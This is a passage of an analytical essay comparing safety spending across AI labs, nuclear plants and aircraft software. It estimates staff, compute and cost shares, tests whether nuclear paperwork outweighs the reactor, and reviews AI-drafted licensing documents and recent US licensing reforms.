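The table compares these shares with the central estimate for money. Anthropic's staff share is a range because the company is growing fast and may have had only about 3,000 employees in March, rather than the 5,300 estimated for the year.

| What the share measures | Safety share | Period | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff at four companies | At most 3.4% | March 2026 | Close to broad |
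| Staff at Anthropic | About 2–4% | March 2026 | Close to broad |
| Compute OpenAI promised | 20% of what it had secured by then | 2023 | Narrow |
| Compute its team reportedly got | About 1–2% | 2023–24 | Narrow |
| Anthropic's research compute | About 6% | One week in July 2026 | Anthropic's own labels |
| Papers at three conferences | 4.2% | 2019–26 | Close to narrow |
| Papers at two of them | 8.3% | 2026 | Close to narrow |
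| Western companies' R&D money | About 2% | 2026 | Middle |

Safety's share of staff is usually higher than its share of spending because capability researchers use more compute per person. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, each paid $1 million a year, 50 work on safety and the rest on capability. Each safety researcher uses $500,000 of compute a year and each capability researcher uses $4 million. Safety therefore has 5% of the researchers but about 1.6% of the spending on pay and compute.

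| | Safety | Capability | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Pay | $50 million | $950 million | 5% |
| Compute | $25 million | $3,800 million | 0.7% |
| Pay and compute | $75 million | $4,750 million | 1.6% |

There are 19 capability researchers for every safety researcher but about $63 of capability spending for every dollar of safety spending. If *p* is the safety share of research staff, *w* is pay per person, and *c*ₛ and *c*ₖ are the compute each safety and capability researcher uses, safety's share of the money is *p*(*w* + *c*ₛ) / [*p*(*w* + *c*ₛ) + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *c*ₖ)]. This equals *p* only when the two kinds of researcher use the same amount of compute. The gap between the two shares widens as compute takes up more of the budget, so a company could keep its staff share constant for years while safety's share of its spending steadily fell.

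The published figures for Anthropic show the opposite pattern, with safety accounting for 2 to 4 per cent of staff and about 6 per cent of research compute. One reason is that the staff share is measured against the whole company, including salespeople, who use hardly any research compute. If half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees do research and safety researchers use as much compute as their colleagues, 6 per cent of the compute would correspond to about 160 safety researchers. If they each use half as much, it would correspond to about 300. Both estimates are higher than Glass.ai's count of 119, which gives Anthropic's complaint some support. However, the figures are from different dates, and AI agents can use a lot of compute with few people involved.

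The money estimate still depends on the head count. The central estimate of Anthropic's safety spending under the middle boundary, about $1,030 million, assumed 530 people at $1 million each. With 119 people at the same cost per person and unchanged compute spending, it falls to about $620 million. If the other companies' safety spending fell in proportion, the ratio for companies outside China would rise from about 48 to 1 to about 80 to 1. With 300 people, Anthropic's total would be $800 million and the ratio about 60 to 1.

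## Does nuclear paperwork outweigh the reactor?

The claim that nuclear paperwork outweighs the reactor has no exact wording, so each version needs its own test. A whole plant weighs thousands of times more than its documents. For the reactor vessel alone, the answer depends on whether decades of operating records count. Some small parts probably do weigh less than their paperwork.

### What the documents are

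Regulators license a nuclear plant in steps. Guerra and Khlaaf, specialists in safety-critical systems writing for the AI Now Institute in November 2025, list five: site and design review, construction, commissioning and operation, continuing oversight, and decommissioning. The owner needs an authorisation at each step, so documents accumulate throughout the plant's life.

In the United States, the central document is the safety analysis report, in which the applicant describes the plant and shows how it would behave in normal operation and in accidents. These include design-basis accidents, which the plant must be able to withstand without harm to people or the environment. NuScale, which designs small reactors, wrote such a report when it asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify its US600 design. According to the NRC's *Application Documents for the NuScale US600 Design*,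 the report was the second of the application's ten parts and had two tiers, a high-level description of the design and a more detailed one.

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. Analysts trace sequences of failures and multiply the probabilities along each one. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its emergency generators all fail one time in 1,000, and the operators then fail to restore power in time one time in 10. The chance of damage to the reactor core from this sequence is 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 200,000 per year. Analysts add up the probabilities for all the sequences they can think of, then estimate how much radiation would escape and how many people would fall ill or die.

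British regulators set goals and leave the licensee to argue in a safety case that the plant meets them. The safety case must show that the licensee has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It draws on the same kinds of analysis as an American application, so adding the two together for one plant would count much of the work twice.

These documents are mainly about the design. Quality assurance records show whether the builders followed it, and inspection records show what inspectors found. A designer can finish a safety analysis report before anyone orders a part, but most quality assurance records don't exist until suppliers start making parts. NuScale's page count therefore leaves out what may be the largest pile of paper at a working plant.

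### The paper trail of one valve

If a plant needs a valve that must close during an accident, engineers first classify it as safety-related, meaning that the plant's safety depends on it. This classification determines most of the paperwork required. GAIN's *Supplying the Nuclear Industry*, a guide from a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, says that parts not essential to reactor safety need no nuclear quality assurance programme. A plant may have around 5,000 valves outside its nuclear systems, and most of them can come with the same paperwork as a valve for a chemical plant.

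A safety-related valve typically collects documents like these:

| Stage | Documents |
| --- | --- |
| Design | Safety classification, specification, calculations for pressure and earthquakes |
| Purchase | Order with quality requirements, audit of the supplier |
| Manufacture | Material test reports, welding records, X-ray results, pressure test |
| Acceptance | Certificate of conformance or dedication file, inspection on arrival |
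| Installation | Work instructions, weld records, inspectors' signatures, first test in place |
| Operation | Periodic tests, repairs, records for replacement parts |

The buyer passes the regulator's requirements down to the manufacturer. According to NEI (2025), the US nuclear industry's trade association, plant owners have traditionally delegated the manufacturing of large components, and the NRC can then inspect the supplier as well as the owner.

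EFCOG's *Procurement of Items and Services from Non-Nuclear Suppliers*, a guide for contractors at US government nuclear sites, describes two ways to accept the finished valve. A supplier with an audited nuclear quality programme can certify that the valve conforms to the order. Or the buyer can take an ordinary commercial valve and "dedicate" it, which means evaluating, testing and inspecting it until there is enough evidence that it will do its safety job. Dedication moves much of the paperwork from the factory to the buyer or a specialist firm.

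A material test report gives the chemical composition and strength of a batch of metal, and a number on the part identifies the batch it came from. During an inspection of the supplier QualTech, NRC inspectors found that it had not verified that these reports were valid or checked the batch markings when dedicating parts. They called this a minor issue. An accurate report is worthless as evidence if it describes a different piece of metal, though it adds just as much to the weight of the paperwork.

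Tracing parts also helps when something goes wrong. In *Potential 10 CFR 21 Condition Counterfeit Component*, Hylton notified the NRC of a possible counterfeit on behalf of Limitorque, a maker of valve actuators, and the company wrote to its nuclear customers at the same time. A customer with good records can look up where it installed the component, which may save it from having to open equipment all over the plant.

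### Weighing the plant

The best figures for a plant's mass come from the NRC's *Radiological Assessments for Clearance of Materials from Nuclear Facilities* (2004), which estimates how much material is left when a plant closes. Its 1,000-megawatt reference plant, a typical pressurised water reactor plant, contains about 180,000 tonnes of concrete, 36,000 tonnes of iron and steel, 700 tonnes of copper and 20 tonnes of aluminium, for a total of about 217,000 tonnes.

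The blog post *Britain and the Nuclear* (2006) quotes a Californian report that gives 40 tonnes of steel and 190 cubic metres of concrete per megawatt of average capacity for plants built in the 1970s. The steel figure matches the NRC's if the NRC's plant runs at 90 per cent of full power on average, since its 36,000 tonnes of metal then come to 40 tonnes per average megawatt. The concrete figure is more than double the NRC's, because 190 cubic metres weigh about 456 tonnes and the NRC's figure works out at 200 tonnes. The two would nearly agree if the 190 were tonnes, so someone may have mislabelled the unit. Taking the cubic metres at face value roughly doubles the mass of the plant, to about 450,000 tonnes, and makes the claim about paperwork even harder to support.

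Newer plants can be even heavier. EDF Energy's *First concrete successfully poured for power station galleries* gives three million tonnes of concrete and 230,000 tonnes of steel reinforcement for Hinkley Point C, a British plant with two reactors. That is about 1.6 million tonnes per reactor, more than seven times the NRC's figure, although each reactor is also more powerful and the total may include a lot of site work.

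A sheet of ordinary A4 paper weighs 5 grams, so 200,000 sheets weigh a tonne. To weigh as much as the NRC's typical plant, the documents would have to fill about 43 billion sheets.

NuScale's application was far smaller. NuScale put it at "nearly 12,000 pages" of technical information, and World Nuclear News' *NuScale makes history with SMR design application* repeats the figure. Printed on one side, 12,000 pages weigh 60 kilograms. The NRC's *Design Certification Application Review for the NuScale US600 Design* records a Revision 3 in August 2019. If the first version and all three revisions were printed in full at the same length, they would weigh 240 kilograms.

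People also cite a figure of about two million pages of supporting material for NuScale. Neither the company's announcement nor World Nuclear News gives this figure, and no first-hand source for it has turned up. It may still be right, because the announcement came before the NRC's review, during which staff could have asked to see much more. Two million sheets weigh 10 tonnes if printed on one side, or half that if the pages are printed on both sides. The table uses 10 tonnes because the higher figure is more favorable to the claim that the paperwork outweighs the reactor.

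| What "the reactor" means | Mass | Sheets of equal weight | Two million sheets as a share of the mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinkley Point C, both reactors | 3.23 million tonnes | 646 billion | 0.0003% |
| Typical plant in the NRC's figures | 217,000 tonnes | 43 billion | 0.005% |
| Radioactive iron and steel in that plant | 6,500 tonnes | 1.3 billion | 0.15% |
| Vessel of a large reactor | 400 tonnes (assumed) | 80 million | 2.5% |
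| Vessel of a small research reactor | 0.9 tonnes | 180,000 | 1,100% |

NuScale's reactors are much smaller than these power reactors, so a large reactor might need more documents. But even ten times as many would weigh only 100 tonnes. To match the typical plant's weight, its owner would have to print two million pages every day for 59 years. The claim is false for a whole plant under any reasonable definition of a document.

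### The vessel and the small parts

The steel vessel that holds a large reactor's fuel weighs several hundred tonnes, and the table uses 400. The licensing documents weigh far less, but the records from construction and operation might weigh as much. Matching the vessel's weight would take 80 million sheets of paper, or about 3,650 a day over 60 years. At a plant with 800 workers, that is four or five sheets per worker per day, which isn't absurd if the plant prints every work order, test result and inspection form. So the claim could be true of the vessel if the count is generous and the plant keeps everything on paper.

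Construction records alone would probably weigh less than the reactor vessels. EDF's *Hinkley Point C a big opportunity for UK steel* (2015) says the project needs over 600,000 embedment plates, which are steel plates set into concrete for attaching things. Ten sheets of records per plate would come to about six million sheets, or 30 tonnes, compared with 800 tonnes for two vessels of the assumed weight. The actual total could be lower, because one set of records can cover a whole batch of plates.

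The claim is more plausible for a research reactor. The NRC's reference research reactor produces 1,100 kilowatts and has an aluminium vessel that weighs 900 kilograms. NuScale's 12,000 pages wouldn't outweigh the vessel, but 180,000 sheets would, including copies and decades of operating records. They wouldn't outweigh the building, whose concrete alone weighs 1,925 tonnes.

To match the weight of a single part, its records need one sheet of paper for every five grams. A 20-kilogram valve would need 4,000 sheets, which is a lot for one valve. A 1-kilogram valve would need 200, which a file of calculations, test reports and inspection forms could reach. A 50-gram bolt would need ten. No documented case of records outweighing a part has been found, but the records for a small custom-made part could easily weigh more than the part.

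Paperwork outweighs the part it covers less often than it seems, because one certificate can cover many parts. If a five-page certificate covers 1,000 rubber seals that weigh 2 grams each, the paper weighs 25 grams and the seals weigh 2 kilograms. If the buyer orders only one seal, the same certificate weighs more than twelve times as much as the seal.

The result changes so much with size because the amount of paperwork depends more on how many separate things someone has to check, and how closely, than on their weight. A 1,000-tonne concrete floor may need no more paperwork than a pump. Concrete makes up about 83 per cent of the typical plant's mass, so the plant outweighs its documents even if many of its small parts weigh less than theirs. Someone who saw the file for a small valve and assumed the rest of the plant was similar could have started the claim in good faith.

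### What the weight of paper measures

The ratio of the paperwork's weight to the plant's can fall when a plant is made safer, so a lower ratio does not necessarily mean less attention to safety. If engineers add a second concrete shell to protect a reactor, they add thousands of tonnes of concrete but perhaps only a few kilograms of documents.

The ratio of paper to steel also makes a light structure look more careful than a heavy one. According to the Californian figures in *Britain and the Nuclear*, modern wind power uses 460 tonnes of steel per megawatt of average capacity, more than eleven times as much as nuclear power. If both had the same amount of paperwork per megawatt, a wind farm would have less than a tenth as much paper per tonne of steel as a nuclear plant.

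Page counts are also a poor measure of effort. NuScale's chief operating officer said that more than 800 people had worked towards the application over eight years. If that amounted to only 100 people working full time throughout, they produced 15 pages each per year. Most of their time presumably went on designing, calculating and testing. The effort behind each page also varies, since one page might report a test that took months while another lists abbreviations.

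A thorough analysis also doesn't make a plant safe unless people act on it. In 1975 the NRC published *The Reactor Safety Study*, the first major probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. Critics pointed out that its equipment data were uncertain and it overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. The NRC moved away from the study in 1979. In March of that year, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Guerra and Khlaaf note that the study had rated this type of accident as one of the most probable.

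The operators at Three Mile Island had too little information and training to understand what was happening, and they deliberately turned off the most important safety system. A longer study would not have helped them. After the accident, the industry focused much more on human error and on safety culture, meaning whether an organisation consistently puts safety first and learns from its mistakes. The accident also revived interest in probabilistic risk assessment, so the study did prove useful, but too late to help that reactor.

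Finally, most new nuclear documents never need to be printed. The NRC, for example, publishes NuScale's application as downloadable files. Weighing a plant's paperwork today would therefore mostly measure how much its staff print.

### Licensing documents written by AI

Several companies want to use large language models to write licensing documents. Microsoft has promoted the idea to the NRC and is working on it with Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships. The reactor maker Westinghouse has trained a model on its own nuclear data. The companies hope to shorten licensing by letting engineers start from a machine-written draft.

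Guerra and Khlaaf object that the documents are only a means to an end, which is that "those responsible for the risks should understand and control them". Engineers who have to explain why a cooling system is safe may discover a flaw and fix it. If a model writes the explanation, the owner may get the document without learning anything about the plant.

Guerra and Khlaaf give an example from Microsoft's proposal, in which a user shows an OpenAI model a table from one application and asks for a similar table for a project in Pennsylvania. They argue that someone who needs this kind of help isn't qualified to work on a nuclear licence. That seems a little harsh, because a qualified engineer might reasonably hand over a tedious table and then check it. But the example reduces licensing to formatting, when the hard part is finding out whether the entries are true of the new plant.

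They also worry that a model can write text that looks compliant but misreads a safety standard or leaves out a hazard, and that people tend to trust what a computer gives them. Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA reviewed the research on using language models for safety arguments in March 2025. They found no substantiated evidence that the models could produce these arguments properly, and no studies comparing the costs of different methods. They warned that moving people from writing to supervising could give them a job they are likely to fail at.

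Some of this evidence is dated. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, which is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Their prediction that checking machine-written documents would take longer than writing them rests partly on an experiment with programmers in early 2025. Better models may well make fewer mistakes and save time. The objection about understanding would still apply, because owning a perfect document doesn't mean the plant's owner understands the plant.

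But it doesn't rule out every use of AI. An engineer could learn more about the plant by asking a model to search old applications or look for contradictions between two parts of a safety analysis report. Licensing has also become faster in at least one case. The NRC approved NuScale's later US460 design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule, though nothing suggests AI was the reason.

If companies do let models write freely, page counts will lose what little meaning they have. At 700 tokens (fragments of words) per page and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, two million pages of safety documents, weighing 10 tonnes, would cost about $14,000 to generate. That is less than a month's pay for one engineer in Silicon Valley. A frontier AI company could do the same for its own models. A regulator would learn more by questioning the company's engineers in person than by measuring how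 much paperwork they submitted.

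## What safety costs in building a nuclear plant

A stronger version of the nuclear claim concerns effort instead of paper. It holds that engineers put many times more work into making a plant safe than into the rest of building it. Money is the best available measure of that effort, and safety adds to the cost of a plant in four main ways:

- Licensing, which means showing a regulator that the design is safe.
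- Equipment and structures that the plant needs only if something goes wrong, such as backup cooling.
- Quality assurance, which makes parts and labour more expensive.
- Delay and rework when the rules change during construction.

No published source divides the whole cost of a nuclear plant into safety and non-safety spending, so any estimate of safety's share has to be pieced together from partial figures.

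### Licensing

According to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*, NuScale says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour on the information for its first design application, and provided two million pages of supporting material for audits by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The labour comes to about 1,000 person-years. NuScale applied on 31 December 2016, and the NRC issued the final rule, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification*, in January 2023.

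The $500 million probably overstates the cost of licensing. It comes to $250 per hour of labour, so it presumably includes tests and design work, much of which NuScale would have needed anyway to have a product to sell.

A certified design can also serve many plants. *A Review of Light Water Reactor Costs and Cost Drivers* (Dawson and Sabharwall, 2017) quotes an estimate of $4,100 per kilowatt, excluding interest, for an American plant of an established design. At that price, a 600-megawatt plant, about the size NuScale had in mind, costs roughly $2.5 billion. The $500 million is 20 per cent of the cost of one such plant and 2 per cent of the cost of ten. The review also reproduces a cost breakdown for large plants in which design, engineering and licensing together make up 5 per cent of the total, so licensing alone is less.

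Regulation continues to cost money after the plant opens. *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017), from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, estimates that it costs an average plant $60 million a year. That figure includes fees, capital expenditure, and $7.4 million to $15.5 million that goes mostly on paperwork. Over 60 years the total would be $3.6 billion, not far short of the $4.1 billion that a 1,000-megawatt plant costs to build at the price above, but a comparison over that period should also include the plant's other running costs.

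### Parts, concrete and steel

The price of a single part best supports the claim about effort. Cadwallader (2011), in *Preliminary Cost Information for Nuclear Components*, collected figures from cost estimators at Idaho National Laboratory. Dawson and Sabharwall give prices for concrete and steel. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) cites the highest figure, which comes from the Electric Power Research Institute.

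| Item | Nuclear-grade cost compared with ordinary | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete, with its reinforcement and formwork | 1.5 times | Dawson and Sabharwall |
| Electrical equipment | Less than 2 times | Cadwallader |
| Valves and similar mechanical parts | 2 to 3 times | Cadwallader |
| Structural steel | 2.2 times | Dawson and Sabharwall |
| Hours to install a tonne of structural steel | 4.4 times | Dawson and Sabharwall |
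| Steels for reactors | Up to 10 times | Cadwallader |
| Some components | 50 times | Institute for Progress |

At 50 times the ordinary price, the buyer pays an extra $49 for every $1 the ordinary part would cost. Cadwallader attributes the premium on mechanical parts to material test reports, weld records, certified welders, inspections and the buyer's own repeat tests. Some of the premium also arises because reactor steels often contain more expensive alloys, and because many manufacturers don't make nuclear-grade parts, which leaves little competition among those that do.

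The Institute for Progress also quotes a former engineer who worked on pressure vessels for nuclear and non-nuclear customers. He recalls that the design work was much the same, but that a nuclear vessel was ready to ship "when the paper weighed about what the vessel did". This is the closest thing so far to a source for the claim about the weight of paperwork, but he may well have been joking, and he was describing one vessel rather than a whole plant.

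High premiums on parts add little to the cost of a whole plant. Dawson and Sabharwall calculate that nuclear quality accounts for 23 per cent of the cost of a plant's concrete and 41 per cent of the cost of its structural steel. That is about $15 and $59 per kilowatt, or $74 in all, which is under 2 per cent of the whole plant's $4,100 per kilowatt, though the two sets of prices are from different years. Most of a plant's cost is for machinery, engineers, supervisors and labour for other work, so any large safety cost must be there.

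### From Chicago Pile-1 to Three Mile Island

The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, had almost no separate safety costs. Enrico Fermi's team stacked its graphite and uranium in a few weeks under the stands of a disused sports ground at the University of Chicago, with little formal paperwork and no outside regulator, and started it on 2 December 1942. The pile had no cooling system or radiation shield, but it did have control rods, a man with an axe to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod, and helpers ready to pour in a liquid that would stop the reaction.

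The pile first ran at about half a watt, whereas a large power reactor produces several billion times as much heat. Fermi's team could manage with an axe because very little heat and radioactive material had built up. The pile is therefore no guide to what a power plant needs.

Nuclear plants were already getting more expensive before the strict rules of the 1970s. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report of a 15 to 20 per cent rise in costs between March 1967 and March 1968. Higher prices for labour and materials, which also affected coal and oil plants, explain some of that rise.

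The number of regulatory guides, which set out acceptable ways to design and build reactor systems, grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The Institute for Progress takes these figures from the energy analyst Charles Komanoff. Engineers strengthened structures against earthquakes, separated backup systems so that one fire couldn't disable them all, and shielded equipment from flying fragments. According to an industry body that Komanoff cites, the changes of the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity and tripled the design work.

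After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, new requirements added an estimated 10 per cent to a plant's labour costs and 15 per cent to its material costs. The requirements also applied to plants already half built. At Diablo Canyon in California, components got in each other's way thousands of times, and each time workers had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing.

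Rework was only part of the lost time. In a 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress, construction workers lost 5.75 hours a week to redoing work, 11 to missing tools and materials, and 8 to crowding and waiting for other crews. New rules caused some of the rework, but missing tools are usually a management problem.

Philadelphia Electric's construction costs show the combined effect. The utility finished two plants at Peach Bottom in 1974 for an average of $382 million each, according to *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012), an online reprint of a chapter by the physicist Bernard Cohen. Its second plant at Limerick, finished in 1988, cost $2.9 billion, 7.6 times as much. Consumer prices rose about 2.4-fold in between, so the cost roughly tripled after adjusting for inflation.

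### Why costs rose

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of the increase. It compared the costs of 107 American plants, excluding interest. Each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity was associated with a 115 per cent rise in cost, when experience should have made plants cheaper. Costs rose even within each of the four standard designs the study checked.

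To find out why, they used a government database that splits the cost of one type of Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts. If account *i* costs *c*ᵢ₁ at the start and *c*ᵢ₂ at the end, its share of the rise is (*c*ᵢ₂ − *c*ᵢ₁) / (Σ*c*ᵢ₂ − Σ*c*ᵢ₁), where the sums cover all 61 accounts. Indirect costs (those other than equipment, materials and installation labour) made up 72 per cent of the rise from 1976 to 1987. Engineering at head office and supervision on site were among the largest of these.

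The 72 per cent is a share of the increase, which can differ greatly from a share of the cost. Suppose a plant goes from $1,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt while its indirect costs go from $200 to $1,640. Indirect costs then account for 72 per cent of the rise but 55 per cent of the final cost. The 72 per cent also doesn't measure safety spending. The last edition of the database, in 1988, attributed the growth in indirect costs to new safety rules, but also to designers' reactions to them, rework, inflexible quality assurance, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale.

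Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of safety rules on cost for only one part of the plant, the containment building. This airtight steel and concrete shell keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They modelled its direct cost as the volume of each material multiplied by the cost per cubic metre of buying and installing it. If workers place half as much concrete per hour, the labour cost of each cubic metre doubles.

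The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Until 1987 the design stayed the same, and the cost rose mainly because work was slower. After that, Westinghouse adopted a design that cools itself without pumps in an emergency. This required a free-standing steel shell five times as thick, which was the largest single cause of the later increase.

Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 per cent of the total rise to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. Safety probably accounts for at least that much, because they classified the new design as research and development, although one of its aims was safety. They say they can't cleanly separate the safety part of such changes.

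The 30 per cent figure covers the direct cost of the containment building between 1976 and 2017, but the Institute for Progress applies it to the cost increase of plants between 1976 and 1988. The containment building made up only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. It is also one of the parts most closely related to safety, so the percentage for a turbine hall could be much lower.

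### Safety's share of the total

Dawson and Sabharwall reproduce a cost breakdown for an American plant of an established design, which can be used to estimate roughly what share of the whole plant's cost goes to safety. As with AI, safety spending is what the builders would have left out if they hadn't cared about the harm. An owner would still want a good deal of cooling and control equipment, because a melted core ruins a plant worth billions. The low, central and high estimates therefore count only 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the cost of the structures and reactor equipment as safety spending. These percentages, and those for the other rows, are assumptions.

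| Part of the cost | Share of total | Safety, low | Safety, central | Safety, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings and structures | 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Reactor equipment | 25% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Turbine, heat removal and miscellaneous equipment | 15% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Electrical equipment | 7% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Engineering, supervision and construction services | 24% | 5% | 10% | 17% |
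| Owner's costs | 9% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | 16% | 33% | 54% |

Safety accounts for about a third of the cost of building a nuclear plant, though the share ranges from a sixth to just over half. At the high end, the owner spends about $1.20 on safety for every $1 on everything else.

The table leaves out interest and overruns, and including them can make safety cost more than twice as much as everything else. Another 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress found that tighter regulation between the late 1960s and mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176 per cent, so a plant that would have cost $100 cost $276 instead. If $16 of the original $100 was for safety, the owner spent $192 on safety and $84 on everything else, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. This calculation counts the whole increase as safety spending, although some of the rules protected the environment from ordinary pollution.

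Counting the cost of delay gives a similar result. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest made up about 65 per cent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from 35 per cent for those begun a decade earlier. That is a rise from about $0.54 to $1.86 of interest per dollar of construction. If safety rules caused the entire increase, and the table's central and high shares apply to the remaining costs, safety cost about 1.8 or 3 times as much as everything else. But interest rates also rose in those years, and many delays had other causes.

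A multiple of two or three is therefore defensible for the most troubled American plants, if safety is counted as the cause of nearly everything that went wrong. No reasonable definition gives a multiple of ten, let alone thousands, for a whole plant, and only individual parts come close to a large multiple.

Unlike the weight of paper, these estimates can be compared like for like with the AI spending ratio. In the central case, a nuclear plant's owner spends about $2 on everything else for each $1 on safety. AI companies outside China spent an estimated $48 on capability for each $1 on safety under the middle boundary. The match isn't exact, because the nuclear figure covers the cost of building a plant and the AI figure covers a yearly research budget, but only very large errors could close a gap that size.

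### Whether the money is well spent

Critics of nuclear regulation say much of this money goes to documentation rather than safety. The reinforcing steel in nuclear-grade concrete, for example, is the same steel other builders use. An expert quoted by the Institute for Progress thinks basic design, training and maintenance do far more for safety than strict control of parts manufacturing. Dawson and Sabharwall, more cautiously, call for a cost-benefit analysis of the nuclear premium and say the industry should reduce the premium if nobody can justify it.

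Excessive costs can also do harm, because a utility that can't afford a nuclear plant may burn coal instead. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* reports on a seven-country comparison and attributes the growth in American costs largely to regulation after Three Mile Island. That can't be the whole explanation, since costs were already climbing in 1967. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) links cost overruns above all to ordinary civil works, outside the nuclear part of the plant.

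Defenders can point to real hazards that the early rules missed. Designers ignored earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault, and the tornado rules came only after someone applied to build in a tornado area. Experts also thought a meltdown was extremely unlikely, but one occurred at Three Mile Island after relatively few years of reactor operation.

The US Navy's record may be the best evidence that strict safety is worth having. Its reactors have run for more than 5,000 reactor-years under thorough quality control without a major accident. The Navy has also cut the cost of a Virginia-class submarine from about $2.8 billion for the first to less than $2 billion for later ones, in the same dollars. It reuses designs and fixes its requirements early, so constantly changing rules may raise costs more than strict ones do. Nuclear ships are still more expensive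 than conventional ones, by about 50% in a 1961 Navy study.

The safety record alone can't show which rules were worth their cost. If a country has 100 reactors, each with a one in 10,000 chance of serious core damage per year, it would average one such accident a century. If it dropped half its paperwork and the risk doubled, it would average one every 50 years, and decades could pass before anyone noticed. For the same reason, a long period without accidents doesn't prove that the paperwork prevented them.

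### Licensing changes in 2025 and 2026

The US government has largely sided with the critics. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to rewrite its regulations and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. POWER magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the order also challenged two principles of radiation protection: that every dose, however small, adds to the risk in proportion, and that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Removing the second might save less than critics hope, because the US Navy and every other country, including those that build more cheaply, also follow it.

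Several changes followed in 2026:

- In March the NRC finalised Part 53, a new licensing framework for all types of reactor. It lets designers show that they meet safety goals in ways that suit their technology.
- In April it dropped environmental assessments for many routine decisions, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026). This rule had been in preparation since before the order.
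- In October it allowed applicants to reuse test data from government demonstration reactors. They must still explain how their own plant differs, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports.
- In November it published time limits for contested hearings of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on how complex the case is. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) says that such hearings often used to take years.

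The NRC says the rules on data and hearings don't lower the standards a plant has to meet. When Trump signed the order, Joe Dominguez, head of Constellation, the largest American operator of nuclear plants, had complained that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

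Sceptics worry about who will ask the important questions. The Union of Concerned Scientists was among the groups that questioned the data rule, and some opponents argued that it could bypass independent civilian oversight. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC is losing staff faster than usual and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that in November the NRC also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

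The reforms mostly target licensing, which is the smallest of the four costs. A quicker decision helps a developer who is paying hundreds of engineers to wait, but licensing comes before construction, when the owner has borrowed little of the money. Larger savings would have to come from cheaper parts, less equipment or fewer changes on site. Reducing changes on site has proved hard. In the 1990s the NRC began to approve complete designs before construction so that new rules would no longer disrupt half-built plants. But builders at the Vogtle plant in Georgia found parts of the approved design difficult or impossible to install, and each change had to go through extra levels of approval.

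## Safety's share of costs in aircraft, medicines, cars and software

Safety accounts for roughly a third of the cost of building a nuclear plant, but nuclear power may be an extreme case. There are also published figures for something like safety's share of costs in flight software, medicines, cars and office computing. No two use the same numerator and denominator, so anyone quoting a figure needs to know both.

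### Aircraft

Flight software, which runs an aircraft's controls and instruments, has to satisfy a standard called DO-178C, issued in late 2011. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, write that projects can spend "up to seven times more on verification than on other development activities". Verification means checking that the software meets its written requirements. At that upper limit, it would make up 88 per cent of the development cost.

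Verification is expensive because the standard demands it at every stage. Take an invented requirement that the crew get a warning when fuel runs low:

1. Engineers turn it into high-level requirements for the software, such as showing the warning within one second of fuel falling below 500 kilograms. Reviewers check that these are accurate, consistent and testable, and that each one traces back to the original requirement.
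2. Designers break these down into low-level requirements that are precise enough to program from, and plan how the parts of the program fit together. Reviewers check the results against the high-level requirements.
3. Programmers write the code, and reviewers check it against the low-level requirements and the plan.
4. A compiler translates the code into a form the aircraft's computer can run. Testers run it and compare the results with both levels of requirements, using normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as readings from a broken fuel sensor.
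5. Analysts check that the tests covered every requirement and exercised the code thoroughly. They also look for code that no requirement accounts for.

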